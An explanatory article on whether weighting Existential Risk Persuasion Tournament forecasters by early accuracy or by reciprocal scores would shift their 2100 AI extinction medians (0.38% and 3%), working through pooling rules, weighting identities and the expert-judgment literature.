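# Does weighting forecasters by early accuracy or reciprocal scores change the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI extinction estimate?

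## What did the tournament ask, and which estimate is to be reweighted?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise about threats to the survival of humanity, from June to October 2022. In an ordinary forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to events a few months or years away, and the organisers score those probabilities when the outcomes are known. The XPT included such questions, but its main subject was the chance that a cause such as nuclear war or artificial intelligence (AI) would kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 or 2100.

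The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) invited superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier short-range tournaments. Domain experts are participants answering questions in their own specialty, such as AI experts on AI questions. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was widest on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much.

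Nobody will know for decades which group was closer. Anyone who needs a number now has to decide whose forecasts to trust, and one way is to give more weight to participants who have shown some measurable skill. Whether that would change the estimate depends partly on what the estimate is, who gave it and under what conditions.

### Questions, stages and payment

The XPT had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams gives these counts in a post written with FRI on the tournament's biological questions. Hadshar reverses the two numbers in the companion post on AI, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

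In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the domains, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update again. At every stage participants wrote down reasons as well as probabilities, and the written record came to more than five million words.

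All participants had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics like the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives a total of 172 questions, probably because it counts a question separately for each date it covers.

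For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, FRI set money aside for bonuses and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. Few people will think harder today for a small payment at the end of the century, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters by how closely they predict other forecasters' forecasts. Forecasters could also win cash prizes for explanations that their teammates voted most useful.

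Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that participants earned no money for the accuracy of their own beliefs about 2100, only for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. FRI's headline figures are mainly these unpaid beliefs, including the 0.38% and the 3%. The payments may still have encouraged people to think harder about the subject.

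### The baseline

Karger recalls that FRI spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to the end of the species. The extinction question asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given date. A catastrophe, in the XPT's sense, is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Hadshar reports these medians:

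| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

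The estimates to be reweighted are the two for AI extinction by 2100, one for each group, in the last column of the last two rows. FRI did not headline a combined figure, and simply pooling these 117 people would give a sample that is three-quarters superforecasters only because more of them took part.

The experts' median for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows over those dates from almost nothing to 2.6. Karger thinks the ratio matters more for someone multiplying a probability by a cost, since the answer will differ by the same factor, while percentage points matter more for someone trying to keep total risk below a fixed level.

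The two groups seem to have differed much less on whether an AI catastrophe would end in human extinction than on whether one would happen at all. Dividing the table's 2100 extinction median by its 2100 catastrophe median gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. This is only a rough indication, because a ratio of medians is not the median of each person's ratio.

A median suits such questions because individual answers can differ by several orders of magnitude, and a mean then mostly reflects the few highest. If one of the 29 AI experts had answered 90%, that answer alone would have added about 3.1 percentage points to the group's mean, which is more than the group's median. The median would have been the same if that expert had answered 10%. On the XPT questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also found that the median of participants' forecasts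 beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. That result came after FRI had chosen its method, and from questions where ordinary outcomes were common, so it supports using medians in general more than any particular median for extinction.

A median doesn't protect against an error that most of the group shares, and a separate survey gives reason to worry about one. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked several hundred members of the public the same extinction questions, and their median for AI by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the tournament's two groups. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities about as small as that of being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When FRI later removed the smallest numbers from the list, several respondents picked the lowest one left, so part of the drop may be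 a way of expressing "very unlikely" rather than a considered estimate. As of 2024, FRI had not repeated the exercise with superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but even an effect much smaller than the public's could exceed the eightfold gap between the tournament groups.

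### Who the forecasters were

Williams explains that the superforecasters either received that label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or finished at the top of later short-run tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc. Their record comes largely from political and economic questions over short periods, so it is only indirect evidence of their skill at forecasting the effects of a new technology over eight decades.

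"Expert" was a looser category. FRI recruited experts by advertising, writing to academic departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and asking its professional contacts to share the invitation. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and FRI took more specialists in AI than in climate change because it had more questions about AI. Karger calls the group a convenience sample and concedes that its members were younger than "expert" usually implies.

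The expert group also leaned towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement quotes figures from the tournament report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is the median estimate of 29 people who study AI and were willing to spend months on a tournament about extinction, many of whom FRI found through channels close to the movement. It is therefore not a reliable guide to what AI researchers in general think.

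Self-selection could also have had the opposite effect. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join, and recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time. If such cases were common, the true gap between experts and superforecasters would be wider than the table shows. Karger is not very concerned that worried experts stayed away, because the XPT's expert figures resemble those from earlier surveys.

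Another commenter puts drop-out at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but a minor one for the final medians. He argues that those who stayed changed their forecasts little and that those who left would probably have changed theirs little as well. The table still counts 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so its medians seem to include the last forecasts of some people who had left. His argument is harder to check for the experts, because half of them left and there were fewer than 30 answers on AI to begin with.

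### What four months of argument changed

FRI had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. At the first, private stage, the median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from where the experts had started. Karger puts little weight on even this limited convergence, because some participants dropped out and there was news about AI during those months.

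Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side moved the other much. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where they could not be proved embarrassingly wrong for decades. In comments under FRI's announcement, some participants instead blame the format, describing slow exchanges in written threads, hastily written notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

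A later FRI project suggests that better conversation would not have been enough to bring the forecasters together. It involved 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk at about 25% and one that put it at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged.

The XPT dispute was more about the consequences of powerful AI than about whether AI would become powerful. The AI experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, a fairly small gap for this subject. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written arguments, the less worried participants expected regulation, technical progress on safety and human caution about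 risky systems to limit the danger. These expectations are hard to test early, and participants did not settle them by arguing, so readers have looked for another way to choose between the groups.

### Beliefs of 2022, and a comparison from 2026

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The medians therefore reflect what participants believed then, and reweighting can change only how much each person's 2022 forecast counts.

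*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent estimates from the institute's recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 fall between those of the two XPT groups. The 2030 figure is close to the 0.35% that the XPT's AI experts gave, although the LEAP forecast covers a period little more than half as long.

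These numbers belong with the table's catastrophe rows, not its extinction rows, because they concern a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which is also the XPT's threshold for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the event as one that AI directly causes, which respondents may have read more narrowly or more broadly than participants in 2022 read their own question. In the same survey, the experts' median for 2100 varied with the assumed pace of AI progress up to 2030, from 2% for slow progress to 10% for rapid progress.

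The panel also has different members. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, as well as computer scientists and people from industry. The difference between 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026 may therefore reflect who answered as much as any change of mind.

There are two proposed reasons for weighting the 2022 forecasts unequally. The first is short-run accuracy. Participants who did better on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 may also have better judgement about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses those questions. The second reason is the reciprocal score, which measures how well participants predicted what others would forecast. Those who predicted best may understand the arguments on both sides better, and so deserve more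 trust when no outcome is available to check their own forecasts.

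## How does a score become a weight, and when can weights move a pooled estimate?

A score for accuracy, or for predicting other people's forecasts, only ranks participants. To combine their forecasts into one probability, called a pooled estimate, an analyst must also choose how much more weight to give better scorers and which pooling method to use. Depending on those choices, the same scores can raise or lower the estimate.

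### Three rules and seven invented forecasters

Suppose seven people, A to G, forecast the same unlikely event, and each person's weight is the number of points they earned on earlier test questions. The table also gives each forecast in log-odds, here the base-10 logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. An increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Log-odds | Weight |
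|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | −5.00 | 6 |
| B | 0.01% | −4.00 | 2 |
| C | 0.1% | −3.00 | 1 |
| D | 0.5% | −2.30 | 2 |
| E | 2% | −1.69 | 3 |
| F | 5% | −1.28 | 2 |
| G | 20% | −0.60 | 5 |

The simplest rule is to keep only the top scorers. The top three, A, G and E, have a median forecast of 2%, compared with 0.5% for all seven forecasters.

A weighted median includes every forecaster. The analyst orders the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the running total reaches half the combined weight, here 10.5 out of 21. A, B and C have a total weight of 9, and D brings it to 11, so the weighted median is D's 0.5%, the same as the ordinary median.

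To compute a weighted average, the analyst multiplies each forecast by its weight, adds the products and divides by 21. This gives 5.6%, up from 3.9% without weights. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.21%, down from 0.28% without weights.

| Rule | Equal weights | Weights from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Median, top three scorers only | 0.5% (all seven) | 2% |
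| Weighted median | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average of probabilities | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Weighted average of log-odds | 0.28% | 0.21% |

The two averages move in opposite directions because the best scorers, A and G, are at opposite ends of the range of forecasts. In percentage points, A is only 4 below the plain average while G is 16 above it, so weighting raises the average. In log-odds, A is further from the middle than G, so weighting lowers the average.

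The pooled estimate from the XPT's real forecasts is also very sensitive to the pooling rule. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converted 163 participants' forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into annual risks. The plain average was about 22 times the log-odds average, and the median was about 2.4 times the log-odds average. An analyst who compares a weighted average with an unweighted median could therefore mistake the effect of the pooling rule for an effect of the weights.

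Grilo had to leave out seven answers of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. The log-odds of zero is minus infinity, so giving one such answer any positive weight in a log-odds pool would make the pooled probability zero. A median can include these answers.

Before using any of these rules, the analyst must also choose how to convert scores into weights. Short-run accuracy in the XPT is a standardised score that averages about zero, so many participants have negative scores, which cannot serve directly as weights. The analyst might double a person's weight for each additional standard deviation of score, or give the top quintile (the best-scoring fifth) a weight of one and everybody else zero. The scores themselves don't determine how steeply the weights should rise.

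### Why good weights may change nothing

For averages, a short identity gives the exact effect of any set of weights. Write w for a person's weight and x for that person's forecast, in probabilities or in log-odds. The weighted mean is the sum of the products wx divided by the sum of the weights. Dividing both sums by the number of people gives

weighted mean = mean(wx) / mean(w).

The covariance of weight and forecast, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, is

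cov(w, x) = mean(wx) − mean(w) × mean(x).

Solving the second equation for mean(wx) and putting the result into the first gives

weighted mean − plain mean = cov(w, x) / mean(w).

Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations (SD), this is the same as

weighted mean − plain mean = correlation(w, x) × SD(w) / mean(w) × SD(x).

The shift therefore equals the correlation between weights and forecasts, times the spread of the weights relative to their mean, times the spread of the forecasts. For A to G, the relative spread of the weights is 0.56. In probabilities, the correlation is 0.43 and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, which gives the rise of 1.6 points found above. In log-odds, the correlation is about −0.15 and the standard deviation is 1.44, so the pooled estimate falls by about 0.12 orders of magnitude. Because the sign of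 the correlation depends on the scale, anyone claiming that better forecasters were more worried, or less, should say which scale they used.

If the weights are unrelated to the forecasts, the correlation between them is zero apart from chance, and weighting cannot systematically move the average. This holds even when the weights are well chosen. If a score perfectly identified the best forecasters, and their views on AI extinction were spread out like everyone else's, giving them more weight might make the pooled estimate more trustworthy, but there would be no reason to expect a different number. Weighting people by height would change the estimate if tall participants happened to be pessimists, so a shift in the estimate is not evidence that the weights are good.

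The identity does not hold exactly for medians, because a weighted median, like an ordinary one, doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. If A's six points went to B instead, the weighted median in the example would stay at 0.5%, while the log-odds average would nearly double, from 0.21% to 0.40%. When forecasts are roughly symmetrical on the log-odds scale and weights change gradually with the forecasts, the median and the log-odds average move by similar amounts, so the identity is still useful for estimating how far the median will move. It is less useful for a small or lopsided group.

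### How far the XPT's estimates could plausibly move

Suppose the correlation between weight and log-odds is a modest 0.1, the weights' standard deviation equals their mean, and the forecasts' standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude. Weighting then moves the pooled estimate by 0.1 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.15 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.4.

The XPT's actual spread was probably a little wider. Converting Grilo's annual figures back into risks by 2100 gives a 5th percentile of about 0.0001%, a median of 1% and a 95th percentile of about 37%. If the log-odds were normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 orders of magnitude. The same correlation and weights would then move the pooled estimate by 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. As an illustration, a shift of that size would move the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to about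 0.26% or 0.56%, depending on its direction, and the AI experts' median from 3% to about 2% or 4.4%.

Moving one group's estimate to the other's would take an eightfold change, or about 0.9 orders of magnitude. With the same weights, that would require a correlation of more than 0.5.

The figure of 1.7 covers everyone who answered, including experts on subjects other than AI, so the spread within either group may differ. The forecasts also aren't quite normally distributed. The lowest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion, nine orders of magnitude below the median. Giving that participant five times the weight of each other participant would lower the log-odds pool by about 0.2 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the effect of a 0.1 correlation across the whole group.

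Chance alone can move a pooled estimate as much. When scores are unrelated to forecasts, the correlation between them in a group of n people still varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n−1), which is 0.11 for the 88 superforecasters and 0.19 for the 29 AI experts. With the same spreads as before, weights based on such scores would typically move a log-odds pool by a factor of 1.5 for the superforecasters and 2.1 for the AI experts.

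Keeping only the top quintile makes the weights even more unequal. A fifth of them are one and the rest are zero, so their standard deviation is twice their mean. Meaningless scores would then typically move the superforecasters' pooled estimate by a factor of 2.3 and the AI experts' by a factor of 4.4. If reweighting doubles the AI experts' estimate, that is little evidence on its own that the scores are meaningful.

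### Where weighting has worked

The longest record of weighting experts by performance comes from Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s. Analysts have used it to assess volcanic hazards and food-borne disease, among other things. Each expert answers the questions of interest and perhaps ten test questions whose numerical answers the analyst knows or soon will. Experts give a range for each quantity, usually as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

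The model scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing mismatches at least as large as the expert's if the stated percentiles were right. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth seven times out of ten scores close to zero. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

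Weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore set weights using some of each study's test questions and checked the pooled estimates on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Its combined score was on average about 1.44 times as high as equal weighting's, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set and check the weights. More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions, but some remained.

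An update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, covers 49 studies. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, with an average ratio of 1.63. To test whether experts really differed in skill, they also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average statistical accuracy exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 studies, when only two or three would be expected if differences between experts were just noise.

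These results apply only partly to the XPT. On new questions, the performance-weighted pools had slightly lower statistical accuracy than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54) but scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. Each XPT participant gave a single probability for extinction by 2100, so there is no range to narrow.

The gain was also much smaller for single best guesses. For one test question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' whole distributions, even with equal weights, the combined median was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, averaging the medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as pooling the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling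 them with performance weights. Once the distributions were pooled, equal weights therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did.

### Rewarding what a person adds to the crowd

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, provide evidence closer to the XPT, using probabilities for events that either happen or don't. For each resolved question, they scored the crowd's average forecast with and without a given person, then subtracted the second score from the first. A person's contribution is the mean of those differences over all the resolved questions that person answered. The method drops anyone whose contribution isn't positive and weights the others in proportion to their contributions.

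Budescu and Chen tested this on volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events, using the 420 people who had answered at least ten. They calculated the weights for each event using only the other events. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the plain average scored 83.7 and the contribution-weighted average scored 88.3, closing about 28% of the gap to a perfect score. About 60% of that gain came from dropping everyone except the 220 positive contributors, and the rest came from weighting those 220 unequally.

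Weighting people by their own past accuracy made the forecasts worse. The distance to a perfect score grew by 39% when all 420 people had such weights, and by 22% when only the top 220 did. The second pool scored higher than the plain average on the median event (89.2 against 87.5), but it did badly on some events. Its lowest score was 9.5, while the plain average never fell below 41.6.

Budescu and Chen's explanation is that people's forecasts are highly correlated, so nearly everyone does well on some questions and badly on others. Past accuracy is then a poor guide to who knows something the crowd doesn't. Contribution scores are higher for those who are right when most people are wrong.

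The test may have been somewhat biased against weighting by past accuracy. Colson and Cooke object to leaving out one question at a time, because people who did badly on the missing question gain weight when the pool has to predict it. In their example, a coin has come up heads and tails equally often, and two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. On the full record, both deserve the same weight. Without one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. This bias should be weaker for scores averaged over many questions, and the contribution weights did well under the same procedure, so the bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

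Contribution weights also beat the plain average on 71 of 90 new events. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied them to a geopolitical tournament that ran for several years. The XPT's short-run accuracy is closer to the kind of score that failed in the first study, because it measures how good a person's own forecasts were, not what they added to the group's.

### The price of unequal weights

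Averaging works because people's separate errors partly cancel out, and unequal weights reduce this cancelling. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which for A to G is 441/83, or about 5.3 people instead of seven. If the weights' standard deviation equals their mean, the 29 AI experts count as 14.5 people. Keeping only the top fifth of them leaves about six.

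For the average of the top six forecasters to be more accurate than the average of all 29, the six have to be much better than the typical forecaster. If everyone's errors were independent and centred on the truth, the six's typical error would have to be less than about 45% of the whole group's. The condition is less demanding when most of the error is shared, because including the other 23 people would not cancel it. A large shared error is quite possible in forecasts of extinction by 2100, but it may well affect the top scorers too.

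Noise in the scores adds to the problem. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues computed weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to the panel's entire weight, depending on which three questions were left out. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights. In one of the 33 earlier studies, on San Diego, equal weights did better on average than score-based weights, however many test questions were used to set them.

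A small group can still do well if the scores are good enough. Budescu and Chen also analysed 13 years of professional forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. For inflation, an unweighted average of the six best contributors scored 62.6, against 57.9 for the full group, but pools of fewer than three people did worse than the full group. For economic growth, neither the full group nor the weighted pool beat a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability, so there was hardly any skill to base weights on.

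Budescu and Chen warn that weighting by test results may backfire when the test questions differ from the questions of interest. In a mild example from their own data, 41% of the professionals surveyed improved the crowd's forecast for either inflation or growth but not both, although the two questions concerned the same economy and looked only nine months ahead.

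## Did accuracy on early questions go with any view of AI extinction risk?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the first study to compare participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risk. FRI scored participants on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and compared the scores with their forecasts for 2100. The more accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about AI than the others. The strength of this evidence depends on how well 38 questions can measure skill and how large a difference could go undetected among about 150 people.

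### The 38 questions and the accuracy score

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, including AI systems' scores on benchmarks (standard tests of their abilities). Some answers were probabilities and others were quantities, such as the price of a kilogram of hydrogen. An error in dollars can't be added to an error in tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an overall accuracy score needs a common scale.

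The Brier score is a common measure of error on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20% has an error of 0.04 and a forecast of 60% has an error of 0.36. To put different questions on one scale, analysts usually subtract the average error on a question from each person's error and divide by the standard deviation of the errors. They then average each person's results and standardise those averages in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute appears to use this kind of unit, because it treats a gap of 1.82 standard deviations as the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile of performance.

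Such a score is complicated by participants having answered different selections of the shorter-run questions. Comparing people only with others who answered the same question prevents someone from looking skilled just because their questions were easy. But an average over ten questions still contains about twice as much luck as an average over forty, so people with few answers will be over-represented among both the best and the worst scorers. An analyst can reduce this problem by setting a minimum number of answers, or by filling each gap with the group's median forecast, which pulls people with many gaps towards the middle.

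### How the groups compared with each other and with simple rules

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost identical accuracy. Among the groups the Forecasting Research Institute compared, the most accurate was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a normal curve, a random member of the most accurate group would score better than a random member of the least accurate about 55% of the time. With 80 or 90 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the true difference could be zero or nearly half a standard deviation.

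Even if the gap of 0.18 standard deviations is real, it would hardly change the groups' relative weights. Doubling a person's weight for each additional standard deviation of accuracy would make a typical member of the most accurate group count for about 13% more than a typical member of the least accurate group.

FRI also put some of the XPT's questions to members of the public who were college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant. That gap is ten times as large as any between the tournament's own groups, which suggests that the score measures something real. But part of the gap may reflect effort, since participants had teammates, months to think and the prospect of prizes, while the public only answered a survey.

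These group scores show no consistent relationship with views on AI. Superforecasters and AI experts were nearly equally accurate, but their median estimates for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%. The public was the least accurate group, and its median of 2% fell between the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

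On questions about unlikely events, a cautious forecaster can be hard to distinguish from a skilled one. Suppose one person gives each of ten such events a 1% chance and another gives each 20%. If none happens, the first person's Brier errors add up to 0.001 and the second's to 0.4. If one happens, they nearly tie, at 0.98 and 1.00. If two happen, the second person does clearly better, with 1.60 against 1.96. Their ranking depends on one or two events, and three years may be too short to show who better estimated how often such events occur.

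The median of everyone's forecasts beat individuals by about one standard deviation, which on a normal curve would put it level with someone at the 84th percentile. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median also beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence that it beat the trend line. On these questions, pooling helped far more than picking the right group would have. Weighting could still help, because the median of a more skilled subgroup could benefit from both pooling and skill.

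### Accuracy and forecasts for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts for each of several long-term risks. It reports that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, but it doesn't give a separate figure for AI extinction. It concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided only limited evidence about whose views on long-term risk are most credible.

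FRI also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and plotted each group's median forecast for 2100 with a 95% interval. The summary shows these medians only on a chart. They are a useful check because a median doesn't depend on whether the analyst uses probabilities or log-odds, while a correlation can change sign between the two.

This check isn't very sensitive, though. Each quartile contains about 40 people. If their forecasts of AI extinction have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is close to the spread among all participants, the 95% interval around a quartile's median extends by a factor of nearly four in each direction. For a median of 1%, that is about 0.26% to 3.8%. The typical forecasts of the most and least accurate quartiles could therefore differ by a factor of two or three without producing a clear pattern.

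The Forecasting Research Institute examined several risks, but this also adds less confirmation than it seems to. When it announced the tournament's results in 2023, it reported that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. The correlations for different risks therefore come from the same accuracy scores and from forecasts that rise and fall together, so several results near zero are closer to one repeated result than to several independent ones.

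In the full report, FRI did find that members of the public with better scores on the early questions tended to give lower extinction estimates. But a habit of giving high probabilities to every dramatic event, perhaps without much thought, would produce this pattern whatever the real risk from AI. Respondents with that habit would score badly on a set of rare events that didn't happen, and would also give a high chance of extinction. So the pattern doesn't establish that real skill goes with less worry, or that the tournament's participants were just too similar in skill for this to be visible.

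### How large a shift the result still allows

Suppose 150 participants had both an accuracy score and a forecast of AI extinction, and the correlation between the two was exactly zero. The 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.16 to 0.16. This result would be strong evidence against a large relationship, because it would be more than a thousand times as likely if the true correlation were 0 as if it were 0.3. It would be only about twice as likely at 0 as at 0.1, which is weak evidence against a small relationship. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 participants.

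If the weights' standard deviation equals their mean and the forecasts' standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the weighting formula implies that a correlation of 0.16 between weights and log-odds moves the pooled estimate by 0.16 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.24 orders of magnitude. This factor of about 1.7 would lower the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to 0.22% or raise it to 0.66%, and would lower the AI experts' median from 3% to 1.7% or raise it to 5.1%.

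That calculation applies the correlation across all participants to each group, but accuracy might be associated with more worry in one group and less in the other. The table shows what would still be possible if the correlation were calculated separately for each group and came out at zero, with the same assumed spreads.

| People in the calculation | Number | 95% interval for the correlation | Largest shift in the pooled estimate | Resulting range for AI extinction by 2100 |
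|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | about 150 | −0.16 to 0.16 | factor of 1.7 | – |
| Superforecasters | 88 | −0.21 to 0.21 | factor of 2.1 | 0.18% to 0.78% |
| AI experts | 29 | −0.37 to 0.37 | factor of 3.5 | 0.9% to 10% |

Even at the ends of their intervals, the estimates for superforecasters and AI experts don't quite meet. To get that close, accuracy would have to go with more worry among superforecasters and less worry among AI experts, both as strongly as the data allow, which is unlikely. The small number of AI experts is the main reason for the uncertainty. For them, a null result would be compatible with a reweighted estimate anywhere from below 1% to about 10%.

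These figures also depend on how scores are converted to weights, because FRI correlated forecasts with scores, not weights. If scores follow a normal curve, doubling a person's weight for each standard deviation of score raises the weighted average score by 0.69 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.16, the estimate would then move by 0.16 × 0.69 × 1.5 = 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Keeping only the top fifth of scorers raises the average score by 1.4 standard deviations, so the estimate would move by a factor of 2.2. The null result therefore allows for larger changes in the estimate when the weights favour the best scorers more heavily.

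Nobody appears to have published an accuracy-weighted estimate of AI extinction from the XPT, but FRI has released the participants' anonymized forecasts, so other researchers could compute one. The correlations suggest that it would differ little from the unweighted estimate. If "close to zero" means a correlation of 0.05 or less in either direction, weights with a standard deviation equal to their mean would move the estimate by a factor of at most 1.2. The superforecasters' median would stay between about 0.32% and 0.45%, and the AI experts' between about 2.5% and 3.6%. This is the most likely size of the change if each group resembles the full set of participants. The table gives the range that chance variation allows.

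### Luck in the accuracy scores

A correlation can be close to zero because skilled forecasters hold the same range of views as everyone else, or because the scores are a poor measure of skill. To see how poor measurement affects the result, suppose a person's score is the sum of skill and luck, and that luck has nothing to do with the person's view of extinction. Luck then adds to the spread of the scores without adding to their covariance with the forecasts. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, it becomes smaller:

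correlation(score, forecast) = correlation(skill, forecast) × √reliability.

Reliability here is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences in skill. A reliability of 1 leaves the correlation unchanged, and a reliability of 0.25 halves it.

Reliability rises with the number of questions. If k is the number of questions and c is the average correlation between people's scores on any two of them, then

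reliability = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

Suppose c is 0.02, meaning that doing well on one question barely predicts doing well on another. A score based on 38 questions then has a reliability of 0.44, and a score based on only 15 has a reliability of 0.23. If c were 0.1, the reliability for 38 questions would be 0.81. These values of c are illustrative, but they show that the 38 questions could make a fairly good test or a poor one.

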